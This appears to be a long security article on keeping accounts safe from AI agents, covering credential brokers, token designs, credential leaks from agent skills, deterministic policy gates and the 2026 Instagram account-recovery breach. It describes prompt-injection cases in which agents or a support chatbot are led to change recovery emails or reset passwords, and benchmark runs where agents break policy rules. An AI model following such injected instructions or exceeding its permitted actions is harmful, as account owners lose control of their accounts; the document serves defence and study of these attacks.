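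*1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) also describes a feature called Agentic Mode. While an agent controls a browser tab, the extension removes its own buttons, suggestions and notifications from the page so that the agent cannot operate them. Agentic Mode works even for people who have never set up the broker. 1Password claims that the agent can then use 1Password only through the approved procedure. If that claim covers automatic sign-in to the web vault, Agentic Mode closes the route that Comet took.

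1Password acknowledges that malicious software running under the user's account on the same computer could interfere with the broker. 1Password also relies on the paired Claude app to report its sessions accurately, although a compromised app would still need the user's approval for each release. Approved logins stay in the extension's memory until the task ends or the browser closes, and for nine hours at most. The integration, which Anthropic calls a beta, runs only on Macs and doesn't support passkeys.

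On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader product, 1Password for Agents, with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity among its partners. An agent that reaches a login form identifies itself with its own digital key. The person sees which credential the agent is requesting and why, and approves the request on their own device. 1Password then fills in the form. The announcement is a press release without test results, and some of the integrations were not yet available. The digital key helps tell one agent from another, but an agent misled by an attacker, as Comet was, would still present a valid key.

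### Matching the password to the site

A broker that hides a password from the model can still expose it to a thief by filling it into the thief's page. The broker can protect against this by checking that the browser is actually connected to the address saved with the password. A model may mistake a fake page for a shop's real one because it has the shop's logo and layout, but the check compares only the addresses, so it rejects one that differs by a single letter.

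Deciding how much of the address must match is harder, because a large company's domain usually has many subdomains, and different teams or outside firms may run them.

| Page that asks for the password | Any page on the shop's domain may receive it | Only the shop's sign-in subdomain may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's sign-in page | Fill | Fill |
| A marketing page on the shop's domain, run by an outside firm | Fill | Refuse |
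| A copy of the sign-in page at a similar address | Refuse | Refuse |

1Password's extension trusted too many of the company's own web pages, according to a separate 1Password advisory. The extension signs users in automatically by giving authentication details to the page that is completing the sign-in. It used to accept requests for these details from any page on 1Password's domains, including test sites and marketing pages whose content came from outside platforms. An attacker who had broken into one of those platforms could have requested the details. A researcher, Guy Fischman, reported the weakness, and 1Password found no sign that anyone had used it. The company limited access to the pages that carry out the sign-in and added a second check on its servers.

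A page can also display another site's page inside a frame, so the address bar doesn't always show the site that will receive the password. 1Password compares the address saved with a login to the frame's address and refuses to fill the login if they differ. The company says this sometimes leaves a legitimate form half filled, and warns that a malicious subdomain or a compromised part of a genuine site could still obtain a login.

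Strict matching fails when a site moves its sign-in page. If a login does not appear in the prompt, 1Password's instructions tell the user to edit the saved website until it exactly matches the sign-in address. This works on a genuine site, but on a copy it would allow the password to be sent to the copy. The check depends on the saved address being correct, and an agent that has landed on a copy may well report that the address is out of date. A user who takes the new address from the agent would then be approving the copy. It would be safer to get the address from somewhere else, such as an old bookmark.

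### Short-lived tokens and keys that cannot be copied

A password gives an agent far more access than most tasks require, because it opens the whole account and works until the owner changes it. Some services can instead issue a token for a single job. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes giving each run of an agent a token that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and that expires by the time the task ends. One example is permission to read three database tables for the next ten minutes.

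The standard way to obtain such a token is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The agent's software presents a token that represents the user, and the service's authorization server returns a new one restricted to a particular service or kind of action. The new token can also record that an agent is acting on the user's behalf.

If the shop from the first section offered a token that could only read order history, an agent holding it could not change the recovery email, whatever instructions it read on a web page. This is better than hiding the password, because the harmful action is no longer available. But it only works if the site offers such a token. Otherwise, the agent has to sign in as a person would, and can then do anything that person could.

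Narrow tokens are still uncommon even in software built for agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a count by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Astrix found that 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

A short token lifetime protects better against theft than against misuse. If a token lasts ten minutes, one that someone finds in a log a week later will have expired. But an attacker who is steering the agent while the token is valid can still have the agent change a recovery address, which takes a few seconds.

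Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A standard called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties a token to a cryptographic key that stays with the agent's software. Each request carries a fresh signature made with that key, which a thief who has only the token cannot produce. Silverlock points out that the signature covers the type of request and the URL it goes to, but not its contents. A request to set the recovery email to the owner's address goes to the same URL as a request to set it to an attacker's, so the same signature would be valid for either. The software around the model therefore has to finalize the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked.

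Passkeys already solve part of this problem for people. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys made for one website. The private key usually stays in secure hardware. The browser, not the user, determines which site the key may sign for, so a fake copy of the site can't get a signature that works on the real one. But each use requires a person to do something, such as scan a fingerprint, which an agent working alone cannot do.

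Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed in November 2026 to give agents something similar. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, would keep one private key for each service in the computer's security chip, where neither the model nor other software could copy it. To sign in, it would produce

s = Sign(k, [site, challenge, counter, mandate, action])

where k is the private key for that one service. The site's address comes from the live connection, supplied by the program that runs the agent, so the model cannot name a different one. The challenge is a random value that the service sends and accepts only once, and the counter goes up with every signature. The mandate is a statement that the owner has signed beforehand with a passkey, listing the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. (The signature contains a short digest of it, not the full text.)

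Each item gives the service a reason to refuse:

- A signature made for another site has the wrong address.
- A recorded signature has a challenge that the service has already used.
- A counter that has not gone up suggests that somebody has cloned the key.
- An action outside the mandate fails even if everything else is correct.

If the checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token tied to the same key. For actions the mandate marks as high-risk, the owner's phone would display the specific action and sign it, so nobody could reuse the approval for a different one. To protect a recovery address, the description of the action would have to include the new address, not just "Change recovery email".

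Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and his security analysis is informal. He also notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so malicious software may be able to use a key that it cannot copy. Websites would also have to accept the signatures. 1Password has published a reference design for short-lived agent identities on personal computers, but calls it aspirational and says nobody has yet shipped it from end to end.

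### Leaks through the agent's tools

An agent's context also includes the output of the programs it runs, so a password can get in even if nobody typed it into a prompt. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a new task. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, on 12 February 2026.

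An automated search for signs of credential handling reduced the sample to 3,156 skills. The researchers ran each skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials, each marked so it could be identified if it leaked. They ran each skill three times on ordinary work and three times on content containing hostile instructions. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and compared each one's behavior with its description.

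Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. Only 83 of these were malicious. The other 437 came from careless developers, and 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in them (73.5%) were exposures through output such as debug logs. For example, a programmer might print a token to check that a login worked, then forget to remove the line before publishing. In an ordinary program, only the programmer would see that output. Agent software passes printed output to the model, so the token enters the model's context, where an attacker can request it through an injected instruction.

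Chen and colleagues class 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as immediately exploitable, meaning that they leaked credentials while running, without needing any special privileges. They call this normal execution, but by their own classification 237 of the affected skills leaked reliably only when the agent read hostile text, so "normal" has to include ordinary work on a page that contains such text. The remaining 54 skills didn't leak credentials at run time but had them written into their published code, where anyone could read them.

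The true share of leaking skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the tests covered only skills that the first search had found. The figure also comes from a single marketplace, but leaks probably persist in the same way elsewhere. Developers removed credentials from 107 repositories after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies. Deleting a leaked password from a file is therefore not enough, and the owner has to change the password.

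A broker must therefore keep the secret from the agent's tools as well as from the model. A broker that gives a password to a downloaded skill relies on the skill's author to have written code that never prints it. On websites, the broker can avoid this problem by filling in the login form in the browser. For services that programs call directly, the agent can send a request without a credential, and the broker can add the credential once the request has left the agent's environment.

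In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker of this second kind on 27 September 2026. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker. The agent's code names a connection, such as the one to the code-hosting site GitHub, and a trusted component adds the credential to requests that go to that connection's registered address.

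The team ran 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. They searched the environment where the agent's code runs for the credential, including its stored settings and the usual file locations. They sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, which would have revealed a credential sent to the wrong place. They also made a request to GitHub that could succeed only with the credential. This last probe was needed because a system with no network connection would have passed most of the others. All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the request, and the credential appeared nowhere else.

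One connection failed because its stored settings put the key in a different part of the request from the one the provider required, so the provider rejected the call. Nothing leaked, but when a company moves its credentials into a vault, some of its agents may stop working until someone corrects settings like these.

Sixteen probes are very few. Even sixteen random trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, and the team chose these probes rather than sampling them at random. The tests left out redirects, in which a server sends a request on to another address, and tools that operate a browser, both obvious places to look for a leak. Tests by an outside team free to choose its own probes would have provided much stronger evidence.

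Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after using their vault product, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. By their own judgement, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can still delete data through a token that permits it, even if the agent never sees the token. They conclude that such a vault is necessary but not sufficient.

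### What a signed-in agent can still do

A broker keeps the valid password (P in the first section's notation) from the agent but gives the agent access to the account (X). Most of the damaging actions on an ordinary website need only that access. 1Password lists as an accepted risk that, after a successful sign-in, the agent's behaviour on the site depends on the agent product's safeguards.

Discarding the password afterwards doesn't sign the agent out. The session token lasts as long as the website allows, and the broker's nine-hour limit applies only to its own copy of the login.

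Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change. In the Comet attack, the extension filled it in for the agent. A broker could make the same mistake, particularly if one approval covers a whole task and the agent can have the same login filled a second time. It would be better for the broker to treat a password field on a settings page as a new request and prompt the user again. One-time codes raise a similar problem, because if the broker supplies both the password and the code, the site receives two proofs of identity but the user has approved only once.

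A user can also grant more access than the approval prompt shows. When an agent asks to sign in to a mailbox to find a receipt, the prompt shows only the mailbox login, but the agent could also use password reset links that the shop, the bank and other services send there.

When an agent changes a password, a broker that fills saved logins can hide the old password. But if the model writes the new one, that password is in the model's context from the start, and hiding the old one has achieved little. Agentic Mode also removes the extension's offer to save new passwords, so the vault could be left with a password that no longer works. A broker for password changes would have to generate, fill and store the new password without the model's involvement. 1Password's documentation for Claude covers only signing in.

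Suppose the broker works correctly. A user asks an agent to check an order, sees the right shop in the sign-in prompt and approves. The agent signs in on the genuine site without seeing the password. It opens the order page, where a seller's message contains an injected instruction to change the account's recovery email, and the agent submits a new one. The shop receives that request in the same valid session as the request for the order page. The user's approval of the sign-in doesn't distinguish between the two requests, so a check that is meant to stop the email change has to examine that request when the agent makes it.

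## Checking each proposed action against fixed rules

A policy gate can check the request to change the recovery email because every tool call must pass through the gate, even in a session the owner opened herself.

### How a gate reaches its decision

A gate for account changes can work in seven steps:

1. Parse the tool call into a typed action, which is one operation from a fixed list with arguments of stated kinds, such as an email address. Refuse a call with an unknown operation or with a missing or extra argument.
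2. Put the arguments into standard form, for example by removing stray spaces, so that two spellings of one address count as the same address.
3. Load the facts that the rules need from the service's own records, never from the conversation.
4. Evaluate every rule that applies to the operation.
5. Refuse if a rule fails or if an error occurs anywhere in the process.
6. Pass an allowed action to a separate component, which alone has permission to change accounts.
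7. Log the call, the facts and the verdict.

The component that makes the change should build its request from the typed action and ignore the model's original text. Otherwise, a call could contain two values for the new address, first the owner's and then an attacker's. If the gate reads the first and the account system reads the second, the system will set the attacker's address, which the gate never checked.

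Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate that follows much the same procedure. Its rules are permits, which open a class of actions to the agent, requirements, which an action must meet, and prohibitions. It combines them as follows, where ⇔ means "if and only if":

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

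The last condition is needed because missing data can be mistaken for evidence that an action is allowed. For example, a rule might prohibit changes to any account that its owner has reported stolen. If the database does not respond, the gate finds no report, and a carelessly written program would treat the prohibition as not applying. LeanGuard treats the missing fact as an error and refuses the action.

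An agent may also repeat a call because it never received a reply to the first one. LeanGuard therefore records each allowed action before running it, so the agent can't carry out a one-time operation twice.

### The authorization theorem and its conditions

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, write the gate's decision as an authorization function:

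σ(action, arguments, context) → {allow, deny}

The context contains recorded facts such as the user's identity and the scope of the session. The function σ is g(a, r) from the first section, with the arguments written separately. The model proposes an action, σ determines whether it is allowed, and a trusted component executes it if it is.

The theorem requires the function σ to be deterministic and not use a language model, and it requires every tool call to pass through σ. If these conditions hold, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is missing from the fixed list or for which σ returns "deny".

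The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system executed a denied action. Every execution passes through the gate, so σ must have returned "allow" for that action with those arguments in that context. But σ always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, and for these inputs it returned "deny".

The hard parts are meeting the theorem's conditions and choosing the rules. The theorem guarantees only that actions follow the rules, so it gives no protection against a bad rule. For example, if a shop's rules let anyone with a valid session change the recovery email, the attack on the order page succeeds and the theorem still holds, because σ never returned "deny".

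Checking actions against fixed rules doesn't protect an account if the agent can make the same change with an unchecked tool. For example, an AI support agent might have one tool that changes recovery emails, which is checked, and another that edits any field in a customer's record, which isn't. The agent could then change a recovery email with the second tool.

Browser agents make this condition harder to meet. Their tool calls are often clicks at a position on the screen, and whether a click saves a new recovery address depends on what the page shows there. A gate that receives only the position cannot apply a rule about recovery addresses. The shop's server is a better place for the gate, because every request to change the address arrives there as the same operation, whether it comes from an agent, a person or a thief with a stolen session token.

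Bhattarai and Vu's position paper includes no experiments. They concede that no program can decide, for every possible action, whether it is safe. Their gate enforces only rules that people have written, and they accept that it will sometimes refuse a legitimate action.

### Rules for changing a recovery email

The pseudocode below allows a change of recovery email only after a recent login, a confirmation from a contact already on record, and 30 days without any change of contacts. The time limits are invented, and a real service would have to choose its own.

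```
decide(call, session):
    action  = parse(call)      # must be change_recovery_email(new_address)
    new     = standard_form(action.new_address)
    account = load_record(session.account_id)

    require  time since session.last_full_login is at most 10 minutes

    require  a confirmation c exists such that
                 c came from a contact listed in account.contacts
                 c approves exactly the address new
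                 c is unused and at most 15 minutes old

    require  time since account.last_contact_change is at least 30 days

    mark c as used
    return allow

If any requirement fails, or any line causes an error, return deny.
```

The account number comes from the session, so the model cannot specify someone else's account. The confirmation covers one address and works once, as in LeanGuard, so an attacker cannot reuse an approval the owner gave for a different change. The 30-day rule counts changes to every kind of contact. Without it, an attacker who had added his own phone number could use it to approve a new email address a minute later.

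The table shows how these rules apply to two requests. In the first, the owner asks the agent to replace an old address. In the second, the agent follows the instruction the seller injected into the order page.

| Requirement | Owner's request | Injected request |
|---|---|---|
| Full login within 10 minutes | Met, 4 minutes ago | Met, 3 minutes ago |
| Existing contact confirmed this address | Met, from her phone | Not met |
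| No contact change for 30 days | Met, last change 14 months ago | Met, last change 14 months ago |
| Verdict | Allow | Deny |

The gate first blocks the owner's request because nobody has confirmed it. The service then sends the new address to the phone number on record. Once the owner approves it, the agent submits the request again.

The injected request meets two of the three requirements because the agent is working in the owner's fresh session. A rule that checked only for a recent login would have allowed it. The attack fails because nobody has approved the attacker's address from the owner's phone, a kind of check that Instagram's account recovery lacked in 2026. But if the service sent the confirmation to a mailbox that the agent can read, the agent could approve its own request.

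These rules also block an owner who has lost both her old mailbox and her phone, even though account recovery exists to help people like her. The service needs a separate operation for her, with its own rules. If the agent could skip the confirmation whenever a customer's story sounded convincing, an impostor could get into the account the same way.

### How much of a policy fixed rules can enforce

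A recovery email is a convenient example because the relevant facts are already in a database. To examine how far the method extends to other work, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard sets of test tasks, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Of these, 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven (9%) stated requirements precisely enough to verify that an agent had met them.

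Hong and colleagues then sorted the requirements in three policies, which covered an airline's customer service, a car's voice assistant and an assistant that handles medical records. After they set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on, 126 requirements remained. Fixed rules could enforce 93 of them (74%).

Simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). Most of these checks compared the arguments of a tool call with a record, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others restricted the format of a call, made the program ask the user for confirmation, or replaced the model's reply with fixed text. The remaining five needed rules about the order of events or the movement of information.

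Three policies are a small sample, and the researchers had language models write the medical one because its benchmark had no policy. Fixed rules could enforce only 34 of the 57 requirements in that policy (60%), compared with 59 of 69 (86%) in the two policies that came with their benchmarks. The requirements that fixed rules could not enforce involved matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. For example, the airline's agent was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, which requires judging what counts as asking.

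The researchers next compared agents that had the policy only in their prompt with agents whose tools also enforced it. Language models played the users.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success, with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
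| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

Changing the model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut violations in the airline test from 52% to 20%, although the researchers could not classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which would probably break fewer rules. With the fixed rules in place, the violation rate was zero in every test, but this result was guaranteed because the same code blocked violations and counted them.

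The figures for task success are more informative, because a gate could easily have made the agents less useful. Success rose in every comparison. The gains for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but the airline gains, measured on only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the refusals themselves helped, because an agent that gets an error message explaining which rule it broke can try something else, while an agent without a gate completes the wrong action and stops.

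### A gate with a mathematical proof

LeanGuard, which appeared in November 2026, addresses a possible error in the gate itself, where an engineer writes good rules but makes a mistake in the program that combines them. Sankar and colleagues wrote both the rules and the program in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that, for every possible history of earlier events, the program returns "allow" only if the action satisfies a separate logical definition of the policy.

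They tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on customer service tasks from τ²-bench, which also supplied Hong's airline test. The policies for retail, airline and telecom customers totaled 45 rules. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of about 1,400 conversations, compared with none when the gate was in place.

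That is 2% of conversations, far below the 20% to 52% that Hong and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted differently. Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that went through and changed something, while Hong and colleagues counted any run in which a call triggered a rule.

Task success depended on what the gate told the agent when it refused a call. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when the gate said only that the call had not run, a significant drop. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the gate. Attackers can use a model's refusals to improve their wording, but an attacker who learns from the gate that a change needs confirmation from the owner's phone still has to get that confirmation.

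Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against prompt injection on DTap, the agent-testing platform from the first section. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But in this test it let agents read data and not change anything, so success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer comparison because they rarely needed changes. Success on ordinary telecom tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An agent that changes passwords needs write permission, so neither result shows how well LeanGuard would protect it.

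The proof also assumes the recorded facts are true. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. When it did, the gate correctly applied its rules to a false record. A real service can avoid this error by taking the confirmation directly from the owner's phone instead of having a model interpret a conversation.

### Who writes the rules

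Someone still has to turn a company's written policy into code. Engineers can do this by hand, but they need to understand the policy's subject as well as the software. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules they considered enforceable because they lacked medical knowledge, such as which units suit which drug.

A language model can write a first draft of the rules without breaking the condition that σ must not use a language model, because the model works before the gate goes into service and the finished rules are fixed. But the gate will repeat any mistake left in the draft every time it applies the rule.

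In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how common such mistakes are. Their program gives a language model one clause of the policy at a time. The model chooses a condition from a list people have prepared, such as "the user has not confirmed", and names the tools the condition should block. The program repeats this five times, keeps the rules that appear in most attempts, and uses ordinary code to repair or reject rules that cannot work.

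The model produced 79 candidate rules from an airline policy. Many were duplicates, and 29 (37%) had structural defects. It produced 53 candidates from a retail policy, of which 7 (13%) were defective. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that carry out authentication, so no conversation could have got past that step.

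After these repairs, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations among the calls that changed a record. The gate cut the violation rate from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate refused so many. Task success on a single attempt went from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and from 52.4% to 50.2% for retail, but neither difference was statistically significant.

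Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have one model draft rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services. A deterministic program checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. A second model then judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, so this last check is still probabilistic.

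Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It searches for a case in which the drafted rules would allow something that a stated safety property forbids, and administrators review the rules before the gate uses them. The recovery rules make a small example. Let L mean a recent login, C a confirmation from an existing contact, and Q 30 days without a change of contacts. The rules are

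allow ⇔ L ∧ C ∧ Q

and the safety property is that the gate never allows a change without C. The solver looks for values that make "allow" true and C false, and finds none. Now suppose that someone adds an exception for customers whose identity a support agent has accepted, written S, where ∨ means "or":

allow ⇔ L ∧ (C ∨ S) ∧ Q

The solver now finds a counterexample in which L, S and Q are true and C is false. The administrators have to decide whether they meant to allow this.

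### Errors that verification misses

A rule can pass both the solver and the structural check and still mean the wrong thing, because the solver compares rules only with properties someone has stated, and the structural check finds only rules that cannot function. In the NOMOS study, a telecom policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which was the only time the policy allowed them.

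Yu and colleagues caught the inverted rule by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay is an easy way to find rules that block ordinary work, but it works less well for rules that permit too much, because it can't include attacks that nobody has recorded.

Comparing the rules with a second set doesn't always expose mistakes either. The airline policy forbade changes to basic economy flights but let those passengers upgrade their cabin. The model's rule blocked the upgrades too, and so did the hand-written rule that the researchers used for comparison. The researchers found the mistake only after another language model flagged some of the refusals and they checked the records.

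Missing rules are more dangerous for accounts than excessive ones. In the retail test, the gate admitted 40 violations, and 21 of them broke two clauses that the compiler had produced no rule for. Another nine were changes to a customer's address. The compiler had produced a rule requiring confirmation but had not applied it to the tool that changes the address on a customer's profile. A reviewer who read only the finished rules could easily overlook such gaps, since every rule in the file was sensible. It is safer to start from the list of tools and find the rule that covers each one.

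Rules that cover more of a policy can also block too much. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 rules of an 88-rule medical policy by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the whole policy and applied the result to recorded runs. Their rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A gate that refused every change would score 100%, though Mondl and colleagues present their result as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy. The two rules that blocked the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. Perhaps the recorded agents had skipped these steps and would have completed them if the gate had prompted them, but the study did not measure whether agents could still finish their tasks.

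The facts that the rules check can be wrong too. ActGov's final decision is deterministic, but a language model fills in some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model chooses from a short list of answers, which limits the damage, but an attacker who gets it to choose a wrong answer can change the decision without changing the rules.

### Are fixed rules too brittle?

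A reasonable objection to the gate is that rules cannot judge meaning. Yu and colleagues found a clear case in a banking test. Their gate allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. No attack reached its goal, compared with 46.5% of attacks without the gate. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker's account number would also appear only in a document that the agent had read, so a rule that checks only where a value came from cannot distinguish a bill from a trap, as a person can.

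The effect of such refusals on ordinary tasks varied widely. In the banking test, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another of the test's settings, the gate lowered the success rate by as much as 76 percentage points. It was most harmful where the agent's legitimate work consisted of acting on names and addresses it had found by reading.

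The natural alternative is to have a model read the whole conversation before each change. Yu and colleagues built such a model, following an earlier design, and tested it on the airline tasks. Agents using it did about as well as agents using the fixed rules, but the simulations took 74% longer. The fixed rules took about three microseconds per decision.

A model that understands meaning can also get plain facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to review a sample of calls, it disagreed with their hand-written rules 77 times. In 30 of those cases, the records showed the model was wrong. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The rules were clearly wrong in three cases, and nearly all the others were questions of interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from the customer covers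 two changes. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, but code that subtracts one time from another doesn't make this error.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared logical rules, hand-written scores and a language model on 20 scenarios, giving all three the same structured facts. All three classified every scenario correctly. Results were much worse without the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that good facts and complete rules matter more than the form of the rules.

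The objection is therefore strong for a general assistant that reads and pays bills, but much weaker for account changes. Only a few operations can cause someone to lose an account, and the facts needed to decide whether to allow them, such as the time of the last login, are in the service's records. The only question that requires interpretation is whether the owner wants the change, and the service can ask her. The service can also run a model-based check after the gate, provided that the check can only refuse actions and never approve one the gate has refused. An attacker who fools the model then still can't do anything the fixed rules forbid.

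## The Instagram account recovery failure of 2026

Attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026. Instagram's owner, Meta, says they could do so because its software failed to apply a fixed rule meant to protect the accounts. Most press reports instead blame the company's support chatbot and describe hackers talking it into giving the accounts away.

### From the launch to the breach notices

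Meta announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026 Meta extended AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports. Users had long complained that they couldn't reach anyone at Meta after losing an account. *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in a proposed class action against Meta, alleges that the company had cut its support staff so deeply that hacked users got no help.

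Meta also promoted the new system as a defence against account theft. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes an example from Meta's March announcement, in which someone logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. According to Meta, a human reviewer might think each change harmless, but the AI would identify the combination as a takeover.

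Attackers used a tool called High Touch Support. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains that people locked out of Instagram could ask this tool to send a password reset link to an email address they provided. The system should have refused if the address wasn't associated with the account, but it sent the link anyway, and whoever received it could choose a new password.

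According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach began on 17 April 2026, was discovered on 31 May, and affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The attackers therefore had at least six weeks. They may have had longer, because Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, according to a 404 Media finding cited by Engadget.

The total is probably an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It warned that some of these users might have been recovering their own accounts. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report larger figures from internal Meta documents. About 34,000 accounts were affected, attackers got into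 20,000 of them, and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. The other 14,000 may be accounts where an attacker reset the password but could not log in, though the article doesn't explain the difference.

The public learned of the problem on the last weekend of May, when instructions spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House, unused since 2017, and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. On 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company had resolved the issue.

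According to the Nebraska letter, Meta turned off the tool on 31 May, cancelled the reset links it had generated, and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, adds that an intruder might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account.

Some users disputed that the takeovers had stopped. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported new cases a day after Stone's statement. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, leaving the service behind it accessible to anyone who could write a script. Nobody has confirmed this. Meta was also sending its own password reset notifications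 while it secured accounts, and some users may have mistaken these for new attacks.

It is unclear whether Meta has relaunched the tool. In June, Meta promised to repair the address check before any relaunch and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. A week later it told users that it had fixed the bug, but it does not seem to have announced a relaunch or described the new checks. Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw show that Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left all its other AI support products running.

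Meta has notified regulators, but no enforcement action or lawsuit over the incident appears to have followed. The class action mentioned above dates from September 2024 and concerns earlier hacks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors, classes Meta's disclosure after the incident as revised but unspecific.

### Two explanations

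Most of the press adopted the explanation in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Security experts told Reuters that attackers had got the chatbot to reset credentials without verifying anyone's identity, and they called the attack prompt injection. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

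Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

| Question | Press and researchers | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | The chatbot, by agreeing to a stranger's request | Ordinary code, by not comparing two email addresses |
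| What did the attacker do? | Talked the chatbot into a reset | Supplied an address that did not belong to the account |
| What would prevent a repeat? | Keeping chatbots away from account recovery, or restricting what they can do | Repairing the comparison |

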